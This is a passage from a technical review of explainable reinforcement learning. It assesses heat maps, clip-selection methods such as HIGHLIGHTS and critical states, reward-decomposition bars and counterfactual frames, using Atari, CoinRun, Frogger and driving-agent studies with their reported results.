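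Huber and colleagues tested five methods on agents for four Atari games, with 1,000 screens from each game. Most of the methods passed the weight check. The clearest exception was Greydanus and colleagues' blur method. Its maps changed little when the output layer received random weights, even though that layer most directly influences the choice of action. The cause was the formula, which adds up the squared changes for all actions. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the weights. Painting the patches black instead of blurring them made little difference.

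The insertion results were less encouraging. The next table gives the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man that Huber, Limmer and André (2021) reported in the study's preprint. Larger areas are better, and the columns separate tests that hid pixels with black from those that used random noise. Occlusion covers one patch at a time with black. RISE hides many random combinations of regions and scores each pixel by the outputs obtained while it was visible. The table omits the fifth method, LIME, which they ran in three versions.

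| Method | Action value, black | Action value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion was best for the action value and SARFA for the advantage, but only when the test hid pixels with black. When it hid them with noise, both did worse than a map of random numbers. When Huber and colleagues made the occlusion maps with grey patches instead, the maps' result for the action value rose from 0.54 to 2.98 under noise but fell to about the level of a random map under black. So a heat map made with black patches describes how the agent responds to black patches, not how much the hidden objects matter in general. These results support the objection about impossible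 pictures with measurements that don't involve human readers.

These numbers also need some caution because the results varied so much from screen to screen that the standard deviations were often larger than the averages. An insertion test also feeds the network screens that are mostly hidden, unlike those it was trained on, so the test itself may cause a low result. And a method that does badly on these tests can still find a large enough flaw, as the blur method did with the hint pixels.

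### Testing what a map suggests

The usual reply is that heat maps supply hypotheses for researchers to test. Atrey and colleagues accept this, which is why they call the maps exploratory. But it justifies using the maps only if enough of the hypotheses hold up to make testing them worthwhile.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested their own readings this way in *Understanding RL Vision*. Their agent played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the network's value output V amounts to an estimate of the probability of finishing the level, slightly reduced for the time it will take.

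Instead of scoring pixels, they scored the activity A in a hidden layer of the network that picks out objects. The program scales this activity up from zero to its actual level in ten steps. At each step it measures how sensitive V is to every number in the layer, and then it multiplies the average sensitivity by the activity:

contribution = A ⊙ average of ∂V/∂A along the way

The contributions add up to the difference between the network's actual V and the V it would give if the layer's activations were all zero. The program then groups the contributions into a few features. The researchers looked at the pieces of screen that activated each feature most strongly and chose labels such as "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left".

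These labels are readings, just like "it aims at the tunnel". If the buzzsaw label is right, then removing that feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other abilities alone. Hilton and colleagues removed it by editing the weights of the next layer. If v is the pattern of activity that makes up the feature, they multiplied those weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which cancels any activity along v and lets everything else through. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that it failed, by cause.

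| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures at buzzsaws became about 34 times as common, and no other kind of failure increased. The second edit was less selective, since collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, possibly because enemies can change direction. Both labels were broadly right. But the agent without the buzzsaw feature still did much better than the original agent did with invisible buzzsaws, so it must have had another way of detecting them that the researchers hadn't found. They couldn't remove more than about half of its ability to see buzzsaws without harming its other skills.

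The coin was harder to interpret. Hilton and colleagues' display marked it as good news for the agent, which suggests that the agent was seeking it, but in training the coin always lay at the end of the level, near a long wall. The researchers describe the ambiguity this can create. If V should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its estimates will be much the same.

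Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) later placed the coin at random. Agents trained on the ordinary game mostly ran past it to the end of the level, and so did the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published. On the altered levels, the heat map generally no longer showed the coin as a good sign. The original heat map may have been accurate for the original levels, but a person who took it to mean that the agent would fetch the coin would have trusted the agent in the situation where it fails.

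A behavioural test can mislead in the same way if the experimenter describes the result with the wrong concept. Di Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze. When they made the line green instead of red, many agents chose the line. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and the network receives red, green and blue as separate inputs. Many agents had apparently learned to find the yellow line mainly through either the red or the green input. The input they relied on could change with the random seed, which sets an agent's starting weights and training levels.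 Even a careful finding about one agent, including those of Atrey and colleagues, may therefore not hold for another agent trained in the same way.

Hilton and colleagues also found that readable features depended on varied training. Two agents trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones, and two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of these agents' features interpretable. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new levels, and the researchers judged between 70% and 96% of their features interpretable. The raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and Hilton and colleagues call the general hypothesis that readable features depend on varied training "highly unproven". If it is right, heat maps will often be hardest to read for the agents that most need checking, although the Sonic agents' reliance on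 the scoreboard was easy to spot.

### Measuring over the whole of training

Beylier and colleagues try to reduce how much interpretation is needed. They add up the relevance on each object, as in their brick-recolouring experiment, and track these totals throughout training, using the same set of screens each time. Because the edges and colours in the screens stay the same, any rise in the ball's share of relevance must come from a change in the network's weights. This partly answers the worry that heat maps merely trace edges.

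In Breakout, relevance moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle before the agents' scores noticeably improved. In the DQN and QR-DQN agents, it later returned to the bricks. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this return was due to the replay buffer, a store of past moves that these two algorithms reuse in training. With larger buffers, the share of relevance on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN and there were only three agents per setting. Measurements from heat maps led the experimenters to a cause they could vary, which a heat map of a single frame could hardly have done.

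In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no points. The agents still gave it some relevance. The researchers then set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance but sometimes chased the worthless one.

Beylier and colleagues have weaker evidence for a simulated arm that had to press coloured buttons. The agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision, and the researchers suspected that they had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more relevance. But these agents barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, so the two groups are hard to compare. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would have tested the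 suspicion directly.

Someone still has to decide in advance what counts as an object, and the method does not handle relations such as distance and speed well. It could not easily have answered the question about Amidar's enemies, because closeness to the player is a relation between objects rather than a set of pixels.

Nobody in this dispute has successfully defended the practice that Atrey and colleagues criticised. A bright region shows that the output changes when a program alters those pixels in a particular way, and Huber and colleagues found that even this can depend on the colour of the patch that covers the pixels. The defenders have the stronger case that heat maps are useful. In CoinRun, researchers used heat maps to find a feature that the agent relied on to avoid buzzsaws, and removing that feature left the agent's other abilities intact. In Breakout, heat maps suggested that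 some agents depended on the bricks, and recolouring the bricks confirmed that this was a weakness.

It is unknown how often people read heat maps correctly. Atrey and colleagues chose three hypotheses because they were interesting or popular, and Hilton and colleagues edited two features they could already identify clearly, so neither study provides a success rate. A viewer who can't rearrange the game or edit the network should ask for a test before letting a bright patch change how much they trust the agent.

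## Which moments of an agent's behaviour should people be shown?

Most of what an agent does matters little, so a few minutes of unedited video, though the easiest thing to show people, can miss the moments that matter. A self-driving car spends much of its time on clear road, where almost any driver looks competent. A viewer who sees only that learns nothing about what the car does when someone cuts in front of it.

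Suppose a dangerous situation comes up at random, once every 20 minutes on average. A three-minute video has a 1 − e^(−3/20), or about 14%, chance of including it. A viewer would have to watch for an hour to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Two agents that differ only in how they handle this situation will therefore look alike in most short videos.

A policy summary replaces the continuous video with a few clips that a program picks from a much longer recording. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced a program of the same name that picks the moments where a wrong move would most harm the agent's results.

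### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The program runs the agent through many games and gives every state a score for importance, which is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

A large gap means the agent estimates that the worst action would lose a lot of future reward. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which picks clips to contrast two agents, gives the example of a car that reaches its highway exit. Driving on would mean a long detour, so the state is important. A mile earlier, a small change of speed would have made hardly any difference.

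Viewers can seldom make sense of a single state, so the program also keeps the states around it. In the original experiments, according to *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), the program ran 50 games and could keep five clips of 40 states each. A clip contained the important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it.

The program fills the summary while the games are running. It adds every state until the summary is full. After that, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring state in the summary only if it scores higher. Suppose there is room for two clips, and the program comes across states with scores of 4, 9, 6 and 12, well apart from one another. It keeps the 4 and the 9, replaces the 4 with the 6, then the 6 with the 12, and ends with 9 and 12.

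To keep clips from overlapping, the program skips roughly the next 50 states after each one it adds, so it can miss a higher-scoring state. For example, if it adds a state that scores 10 and one that scores 40 comes 20 steps later, it skips the second state, and the clip ends before reaching it. Over many games, however, a similar state is likely to turn up again.

The most important states also tend to resemble one another, so a summary of a Pac-Man agent could consist of five narrow escapes from ghosts. Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose the summary holds a ghost scene with a score of 9 and a power-pellet scene with a score of 6, and a second ghost scene scores 8. The basic version replaces the pellet scene with the second ghost scene. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two ghost scenes and leaves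 the summary unchanged because the new one scores lower.

This requires a measure of similarity. For Atari Pac-Man, Huber and colleagues used the distance between raw screen images. This is simple to compute, but the same kind of escape can count as two different scenes if it happens in two corners of the maze.

### Which gap should count?

The gap between best and worst depends on a single bad action, however many good ones there are. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average instead, and call a state critical if the result exceeds a threshold:

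max Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over all actions

This is the agent's estimate of the loss from choosing an action at random. Huber and colleagues tried a third score, the best value minus the second-best, when they adapted HIGHLIGHTS to the nine actions of the Atari game. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so their values for those actions were based on little experience and could be arbitrarily low. A gap measured from the worst action would therefore mean little.

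The next table applies the three scores to states with four actions.

| Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −5, −5, −5 | 15 | 11.25 | 15 |
| 10, 10, 10, −5 | 15 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 10, 10, −5, −5 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |

In the first state only one action avoids the loss, and in the second only one action causes it. The original HIGHLIGHTS score is the same for both, while Huang and colleagues' score is three times as high for the first. The third state illustrates a weakness in the score that Huber and colleagues chose. They note that "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect in Pac-Man. If those two moves are the only ones that save Pac-Man from a ghost, the best and second-best values are equal, and the state scores no higher than one where Pac-Man is moving down an empty corridor.

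Huang and colleagues also define critical states without action values, using the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

With four equally likely actions, the entropy H is 1.39. If the agent picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, H is 0.17. A state counts as critical when H is low, because the agent then strongly prefers a few actions. But many training methods produce agents that nearly always pick the same action in a given state, whether or not the choice matters, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward so that the agent acts randomly where this loses little reward. They still found action values more reliable, because an agent can also get the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

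### Do people judge Pac-Man agents better from important clips?

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, so that one played well, one moderately and one badly. People watched summaries of two agents at a time and picked the better player, with a bonus for correct answers. In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, from random clips, and from the first clips of the recording. In the second, 48 people saw summaries made by the basic HIGHLIGHTS program, by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and from random clips. People chose correctly more often with either version of HIGHLIGHTS than with the other summaries, and more often with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with the basic program. In the text of their later account, Huber and colleagues attribute the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over the basic program to the comparison between the medium and good agents, but in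 a caption they attribute it to the comparison between the bad and medium agents.

Huber and colleagues then ran a larger study with neural-network agents. They used the three Pac-Man players with different rewards described earlier, so the agents differed in their goals as well as their skill. They recorded 10,000 steps of each agent and made summaries of five clips, each showing a chosen state with ten states on either side. They also blacked out the score.

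The 133 participants formed four groups. Two groups saw random clips and two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and one group of each pair also saw green heat maps laid over the video. In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. They gained points for objects that fitted the agent's goal or its main source of information, and lost points for others. In the second task, they chose which of two agents should play for them. The table gives the averages, with the choices converted to percentages.

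| What participants saw | Correct choices between agents | Score for picking objects, all three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with heat maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important clips with heat maps | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips without heat maps did little better than chance. Important clips improved resolution, raising the share of correct choices to 70% (p = 0.014). When both groups had heat maps, the difference was smaller and no longer significant. The evidence from the first task is stronger, because participants who saw important clips picked objects significantly better both with and without heat maps. They were also more satisfied with the videos in that task.

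Adding heat maps produced no significant improvement on either task. The results closest to significance were the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.062) and the rise in the average score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 with important clips (p = 0.088). With random clips, the score for picking objects fell by half when participants also saw heat maps. Huber and colleagues appear to have tested only for improvements, so their tests don't show whether this fall was due to chance.

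Most participants seem to have ignored the heat maps. On average, fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. The maps move quickly in a video and are easy to misread. In pilot studies, some people thought a map with many bright areas showed a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. Among the nineteen participants who had taken a course in AI or done research in it, those who saw heat maps chose between agents more accurately than those who didn't. But each group had only four or five such people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

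The maps did seem to help in one way, as more of the people who saw them noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. Clips of important moments, by contrast, helped people name the agents' goals, such as power pellets or edible ghosts. Other researchers have combined clips with reward bars, which show goals more directly.

### Choosing between two drivers

Huang and colleagues tested critical states in a highway driving simulation, where an agent steers past slower cars. They trained one agent for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The first crashed about once every 700 steps and the second about once every 640. Both crashed this often partly because they could only steer and some crashes were unavoidable. The weaker agent also failed in a few simple situations that the stronger one could handle.

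To choose what to show, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each driver and kept the most critical tenth. They then sorted these 1,000 states into ten groups by similarity of activity in the network's last hidden layer, and showed the most critical state from each. The grouping serves the same purpose as the diversity rule in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but it compares states by how the network represents them instead of by how they look.

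Sixty people took part. One group saw each driver's ten critical states, another saw a one-minute video of each driver, and a third saw how each acted in random states. Participants then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control from each driver.

Only people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker driver than from the stronger one (p = 0.001). They also gave the stronger driver higher trust ratings, but neither that preference nor the difference between groups was significant. People who saw a one-minute video showed a similar but less consistent preference in their ratings. Those who saw random states rated the two drivers about the same.

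Viewers of critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either driver. Critical states widened the gap between the drivers, as Display 2 did in the worked example, but also raised trust in both, as Display 1 did. Huang and colleagues count the higher trust as a benefit. Higher trust is a benefit only where the driver can handle the situation, and the weaker driver failed in at least two of the seven critical situations. Their main test pools all seven, so it doesn't show whether people would have taken over in the situations where that driver failed.

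The crash rates also make it hard to say how large the gap in trust should have been. The weaker driver crashed only about 9% more often per step, so a viewer who trusted the two almost equally would have been roughly right about their overall reliability. Participants gave ratings instead of steering, so the study measured what they expected to do, without the time pressure of a real takeover.

### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

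HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both choose moments where the agent sees a lot at stake. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that viewers also need other kinds of moment, and compared several ways of choosing them:

- **Frequent and rare states**, which the program finds by counting how often the agent visits each state.
- **Certain and uncertain states**, where the agent's past choices were concentrated on a few actions or spread over many.
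- **Maxima and minima**, states that the agent values at least as highly as any state that can follow, or no more highly than any of them.
- **Sequences**, which follow the agent's most likely path from a minimum to a maximum.

They tested these on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road full of cars and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. A second could see cars from farther away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves, and it reached level 2.0. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for getting a frog home. It never crossed the river or left level 1.

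Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. The researchers called the agents "players" in the instructions so that participants would think the agents were human. Participants rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers then compared the pattern of ratings across the three agents with the agents' actual levels and lives lost. In the table, 0 means the two patterns match and 1 means they differ as much as possible.

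| Clips in the summary | Error about levels reached | Error about help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare states only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain states only | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

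People shown frequent states judged correctly how far the agents would get but were badly wrong about which needed help, and rare states had the opposite effect. Mixing the two worked well for both questions. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. The figures for minima support this, but the case against good moments is weaker, because clips of certain states gave nearly the right ranking on both questions. Good moments did worse when the researchers compared people's ratings of a single agent with its own performance. When people rated the level the far-sighted agent would reach, the error on a similar scale was 0.95 with maxima and 0.48 with minima. Good moments may therefore be enough to rank some agents and still be a poor guide to how far to trust one of them.

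Adding more kinds of clip did not always help. The summary with one clip of each kind left people least confident and gave them a poor idea of the agents, perhaps because they couldn't tell why the clips differed so much. People were most confident after watching the single sequence. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding a short description of what each clip represents, along with figures for the agent's overall performance. The performance figures seem especially useful, since clips picked for being unusual can't show how often the agent fails.

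None of the eleven summaries gave people an accurate idea of the agent that avoided the river. People thought it needed practice everywhere, when its difficulty was jumping onto logs. Its behaviour was so repetitive that every method selected much the same clips. The scoring would not have credited a viewer who spotted the difficulty either, because it measured the need for practice in each area by the number of deaths there, and this agent never died in the river because it never went in.

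### Dangers that the agent has not learned

A more serious problem with all the scores based on action values is that the values are the agent's own estimates. Suppose one move at a junction is worth 10, while the other three lead to a ghost and are actually worth −200. A badly trained agent might estimate the four values as 10, 9, 9 and 9. The gap between best and worst is then 1, and the gap between best and average is 0.75. Both gaps are small because the agent doesn't know that three of the moves are dangerous, so the summary will leave out the moment a viewer would most need to see.

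Huang and colleagues reply that a missing moment is itself a warning. If someone who knows how to drive looks through a car's critical states and finds no red light, she can infer that the car doesn't treat stopping at one as essential. She can then refuse to use the car, or use it and take over at red lights. She needs to see the agent's critical states to know when to take over. In a situation she considers critical, she can leave the agent in control if the set includes that situation with the right action, but should take over if the situation is missing.

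Their other study, with 72 people, tested this reasoning on Pong. The researchers built five sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error. One set was correct. Another left out the moments when the paddle must move up at once to reach the ball. Two included moments that were not critical, and in the last, the agent took the wrong action at a critical moment. A sixth group saw no states and was told only that the agent wins 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six positions, two of them critical, and said whether they would take control in each.

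People who saw the set with the wrong action trusted the agent less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control significantly more often in some positions. The set with a missing moment did not lower any of these ratings. People who saw a set with a missing or superfluous moment tended to take control more often in the critical positions, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set also took control in these positions, although they had just watched the agent handle similar ones.

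With about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But Pong should be a favourable case for the reply, because participants understood the game, it has few kinds of critical moment, and the faulty set omitted an obvious one. Huang and colleagues suggest that because the game is so simple, people assumed an agent that could hit one ball could hit the others. People may be more suspicious in a harder task, but they would also have many more possible omissions to consider.

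Showing only a few clips makes the inference harder still. In the driving study, viewers saw ten of the 1,000 states in each driver's most critical tenth. A red light could be absent from the summary because the agent doesn't treat it as critical, because it was grouped with a more critical state, or because no red light came up in the recording. Only the first is a reason to distrust the agent, and viewers can't tell which one applies.

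Choosing clips by how often a state occurs partly avoids the problem, because a rare state can enter the summary even if it is unimportant by the agent's own values. However, people in the Frogger study who saw only rare states badly misjudged how far the agents would get, and no method can pick a moment that never happened. Clips of ordinary games could not have shown, for example, how the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle play without it. To reveal dangers like this, someone who knows the task has to think of the situation and put the agent in it.

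### Teaching with mistakes

Another approach is to choose examples according to what people get wrong. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested this with simulated robots on small grids. In one task, a taxi delivers a package, losing 1 point for every move and more for crossing mud. People have to work out from demonstrations how the taxi weighs these penalties, then predict its route on a new grid.

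Each demonstration rules out some possibilities. If w lists the rewards and costs attached to mud, moves and so on, and μ adds up how much of each the robot meets along a route, then the robot's choice implies

w · (μ of the chosen route − μ of another route) ≥ 0

Suppose the taxi takes 8 moves to go around a patch of mud that it could have crossed in 6. The penalty for crossing the mud must be equivalent to at least 2 moves. If the taxi crosses the mud in 6 moves when the way around would take 10, the penalty is at most 4. A viewer who has seen both demonstrations can predict that the taxi will take a detour of one extra move but not of five. The teaching program chooses demonstrations that narrow down these penalties step by step and correct likely misunderstandings. A moment can be useful for this even if little is at stake for the robot.

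Narayan added incorrect routes to these lessons. One group predicted the robot's route on practice grids, a second also explained its predictions, and a third saw an incorrect route, explained the mistake and corrected it. The incorrect routes were common mistakes by people in an earlier study that used the same lessons, not failures of the robot, so people could learn the robot's policy from them but not where it is unreliable.

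Of the 39 participants, 30 came back for a second test one to one and a half days later. None of Narayan's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they predicted the best route, how much reward their routes lost, how well they thought they understood the robot or how tiring they found the lessons. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse, but the difference in improvement was not significant for correct routes (p = 0.59) or lost reward (p = 0.23), and only 8 of the 13 people in the second group had returned. Narayan nevertheless presents this pattern in the abstract as a sign of better retention.

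The written explanations are more informative about how people use demonstrations. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards. These 15 generally predicted the robot's routes better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. This way of thinking may help, or people who are good at such puzzles may tend to think this way. Narayan estimates that a proper test of wrong examples would need 20 to 40 people in each group, whereas this one started with 12 to 14.

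## Can a display show what an agent values, or what would change its action?

Narayan's participants had to infer a robot's costs and rewards from its behaviour. Reward bars show the agent's estimates of its costs and rewards. Altered images show what would have to change in a scene for the agent to act differently.

### Splitting the value of a move

An ordinary agent learns one action value for each move, which lumps together everything it expects to gain and lose. With reward decomposition, the designer sorts the rewards into kinds, such as points for dots and penalties for ghosts, and the agent learns a separate action value for each kind k. The total is their sum:

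Q(s,a) = Σₖ Qₖ(s,a)

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction and the agent has these estimates:

| Move | Dots | Ghosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent goes left because left has a total value of 3 and right has a total value of 1. A bar chart of the parts shows that left is 3 points better for dots and 1 point worse for ghosts, so the agent goes left for the dots, despite the ghosts. The chart also shows how close the decision is, since the agent would turn right if the ghost value for going left fell below −3.

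Researchers first split rewards like this to speed up learning, because each kind of reward usually depends on only part of the screen. HRA, which reached its record Pac-Man score with stored moves, was one example. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) then proposed showing people the separate rewards.

Each part learns from its own kind of reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used a training method called SARSA, which corrects every part after each move:

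Qₖ(s,a) ← Qₖ(s,a) + α(rₖ + γQₖ(s′,a′) − Qₖ(s,a))

Here a′ is the move the agent makes next. All the parts use the same a′, so the bars describe a single course of play. The bars can mislead if each part uses its own best next move instead. Suppose Pac-Man is one step away from the junction above, with γ = 0.9 and nothing to gain on the way. The agent will turn left, so the bars should be 3.6 for dots and −0.9 for ghosts. If the ghost part uses a right turn, its bar is 0, and the chart doesn't show the danger the agent is heading for.

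### Do the bars help people understand an agent?

Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of four areas to attack. The game had six kinds of reward, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, formed four groups. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw heat maps, reward bars, or both. At 14 points in the game, participants predicted the next attack, then saw what the agent did and their group's display. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

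Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group that saw the game alone (p = 0.005), but this doesn't establish that people need both. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen bars, with or without heat maps, did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Some of the bars' advantage may have come from the instructions. They described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and people got credit for writing that the agent tries to maximise its score.

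The bars also exposed a fault in the agent's estimates. The agent often predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts, even when attacking enemies, although after training it never seemed to attack a friend when it had an alternative. During training, it had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring. SARSA included the losses from those moves in its estimates, which stayed the same when the random moves stopped after training. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so if the bars had made no difference, all eight would have been in that group only about once in 256 times. Most of the people who saw the bars still didn't mention the fault.

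No display consistently helped people predict the next attack. At three of the 14 points, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A person can evidently describe an agent better without being able to predict its next action.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined the bars with moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS. In one study, 127 people judged four simulated highway drivers, and in another, 159 people judged three Pac-Man players. In each study, two groups saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS and two saw randomly sampled ones. One group of each pair saw still images with reward bars, and the other saw short videos without them. Participants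 compared two kinds of reward at a time, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent put first, or that it was indifferent.

Bars improved the answers in both studies (p < 0.02 for the drivers and p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). The selected moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars (p = 0.002). Adding selected moments to the bars made no significant difference overall. Septon and colleagues point to a few closer cases where the combination seemed to help, including a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars and selected moments were right about this driver 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people with bars and random moments. That gap could easily be due to chance.

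Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited reward bars unusually well. For the Pac-Man agents, they determined the correct answers partly from the action values, which the bars display. A participant could therefore answer correctly by reading the chart, without knowing how the agent would play. Septon and colleagues also write that their training update used each part individually. If this means that each part assumed its own best next move, their bars may have hidden some dangers in the way described above.

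### What the bars leave out

A tall bar may reflect how many items there are rather than how much the agent gains from each one. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, a dot earned 1 point and a power pellet 5, but an agent with no special weighting concentrated on dots because the maze has so many of them. A viewer may therefore be wrong to infer from a tall bar for dots that the agent would choose one dot over one pellet.

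The bars don't show when a reward will arrive or how likely it is. With γ = 0.9, a bar of about 36 points for edible ghosts could stand for a guaranteed catch worth 200 points sixteen steps later, or for a one-in-five chance of the same catch one step later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses the timing by splitting each kind of reward further by the step at which the agent expects it.

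Each reward bar is also a forecast, and it can be badly wrong, as when the strategy agent overestimated a penalty. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a program that simulates what would happen if an agent acted differently. COViz reloads the simulation at a chosen moment, forces the agent to take its second-best action, and then lets it follow its own policy for seven steps. The viewer sees this alternative beside the agent's real path. In two studies with highway-driving agents, people who saw both COViz and reward bars ranked the agents' preferences more accurately than people who saw only one of them. Such a replay could show that a predicted penalty never occurs, but it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment.

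Reward bars also require the reward to be a sum of parts that people can understand. If a game multiplies the points for dots by the number of lives left, the result does not belong to any single bar. In CoinRun, where the coin is the only reward, the chart would have one bar labelled "coin", whether the agent had learned to recognise the coin or the wall behind it.

In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain agents, one model reads the code that calculates the reward, identifies its components and rewrites the code to return each one separately. The designer doesn't have to split the reward by hand, but the system can't create components that the reward doesn't have. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which kinds of reward make sense to them, because a correct split is of little use to someone who doesn't think about the task in those terms.

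### Altering a frame until the agent acts differently

A counterfactual image should differ as little as possible from the original but lead the agent to choose another action. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour in the original but takes the direct route when the nearby ghost is removed, that suggests the ghost was the reason for the detour. Counterfactual images do not require separate rewards.

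Changing pixels until an agent's action changes may explain nothing, because changes too small for a person to see can sometimes be enough. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a network to draw whole Atari frames.

Their encoder compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and their generator redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. If the 16 numbers already contained all the necessary information, the generator could ignore the probabilities. To prevent this, a third network learns to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. The generator then has to rely on the probabilities to redraw the parts of the frame related to the action, so changing them changes the picture.

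The program also has to find suitable new probabilities. Giving the desired action a probability of 100% could produce an unrealistic picture, because the agent may never have produced such probabilities. Instead, the program starts from the activity in the agent's last hidden layer and compresses it into a point z₀. It then searches for a nearby point z that makes the desired action a′ more likely, by minimising

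‖z − z₀‖² + ln(1 − P(a′))

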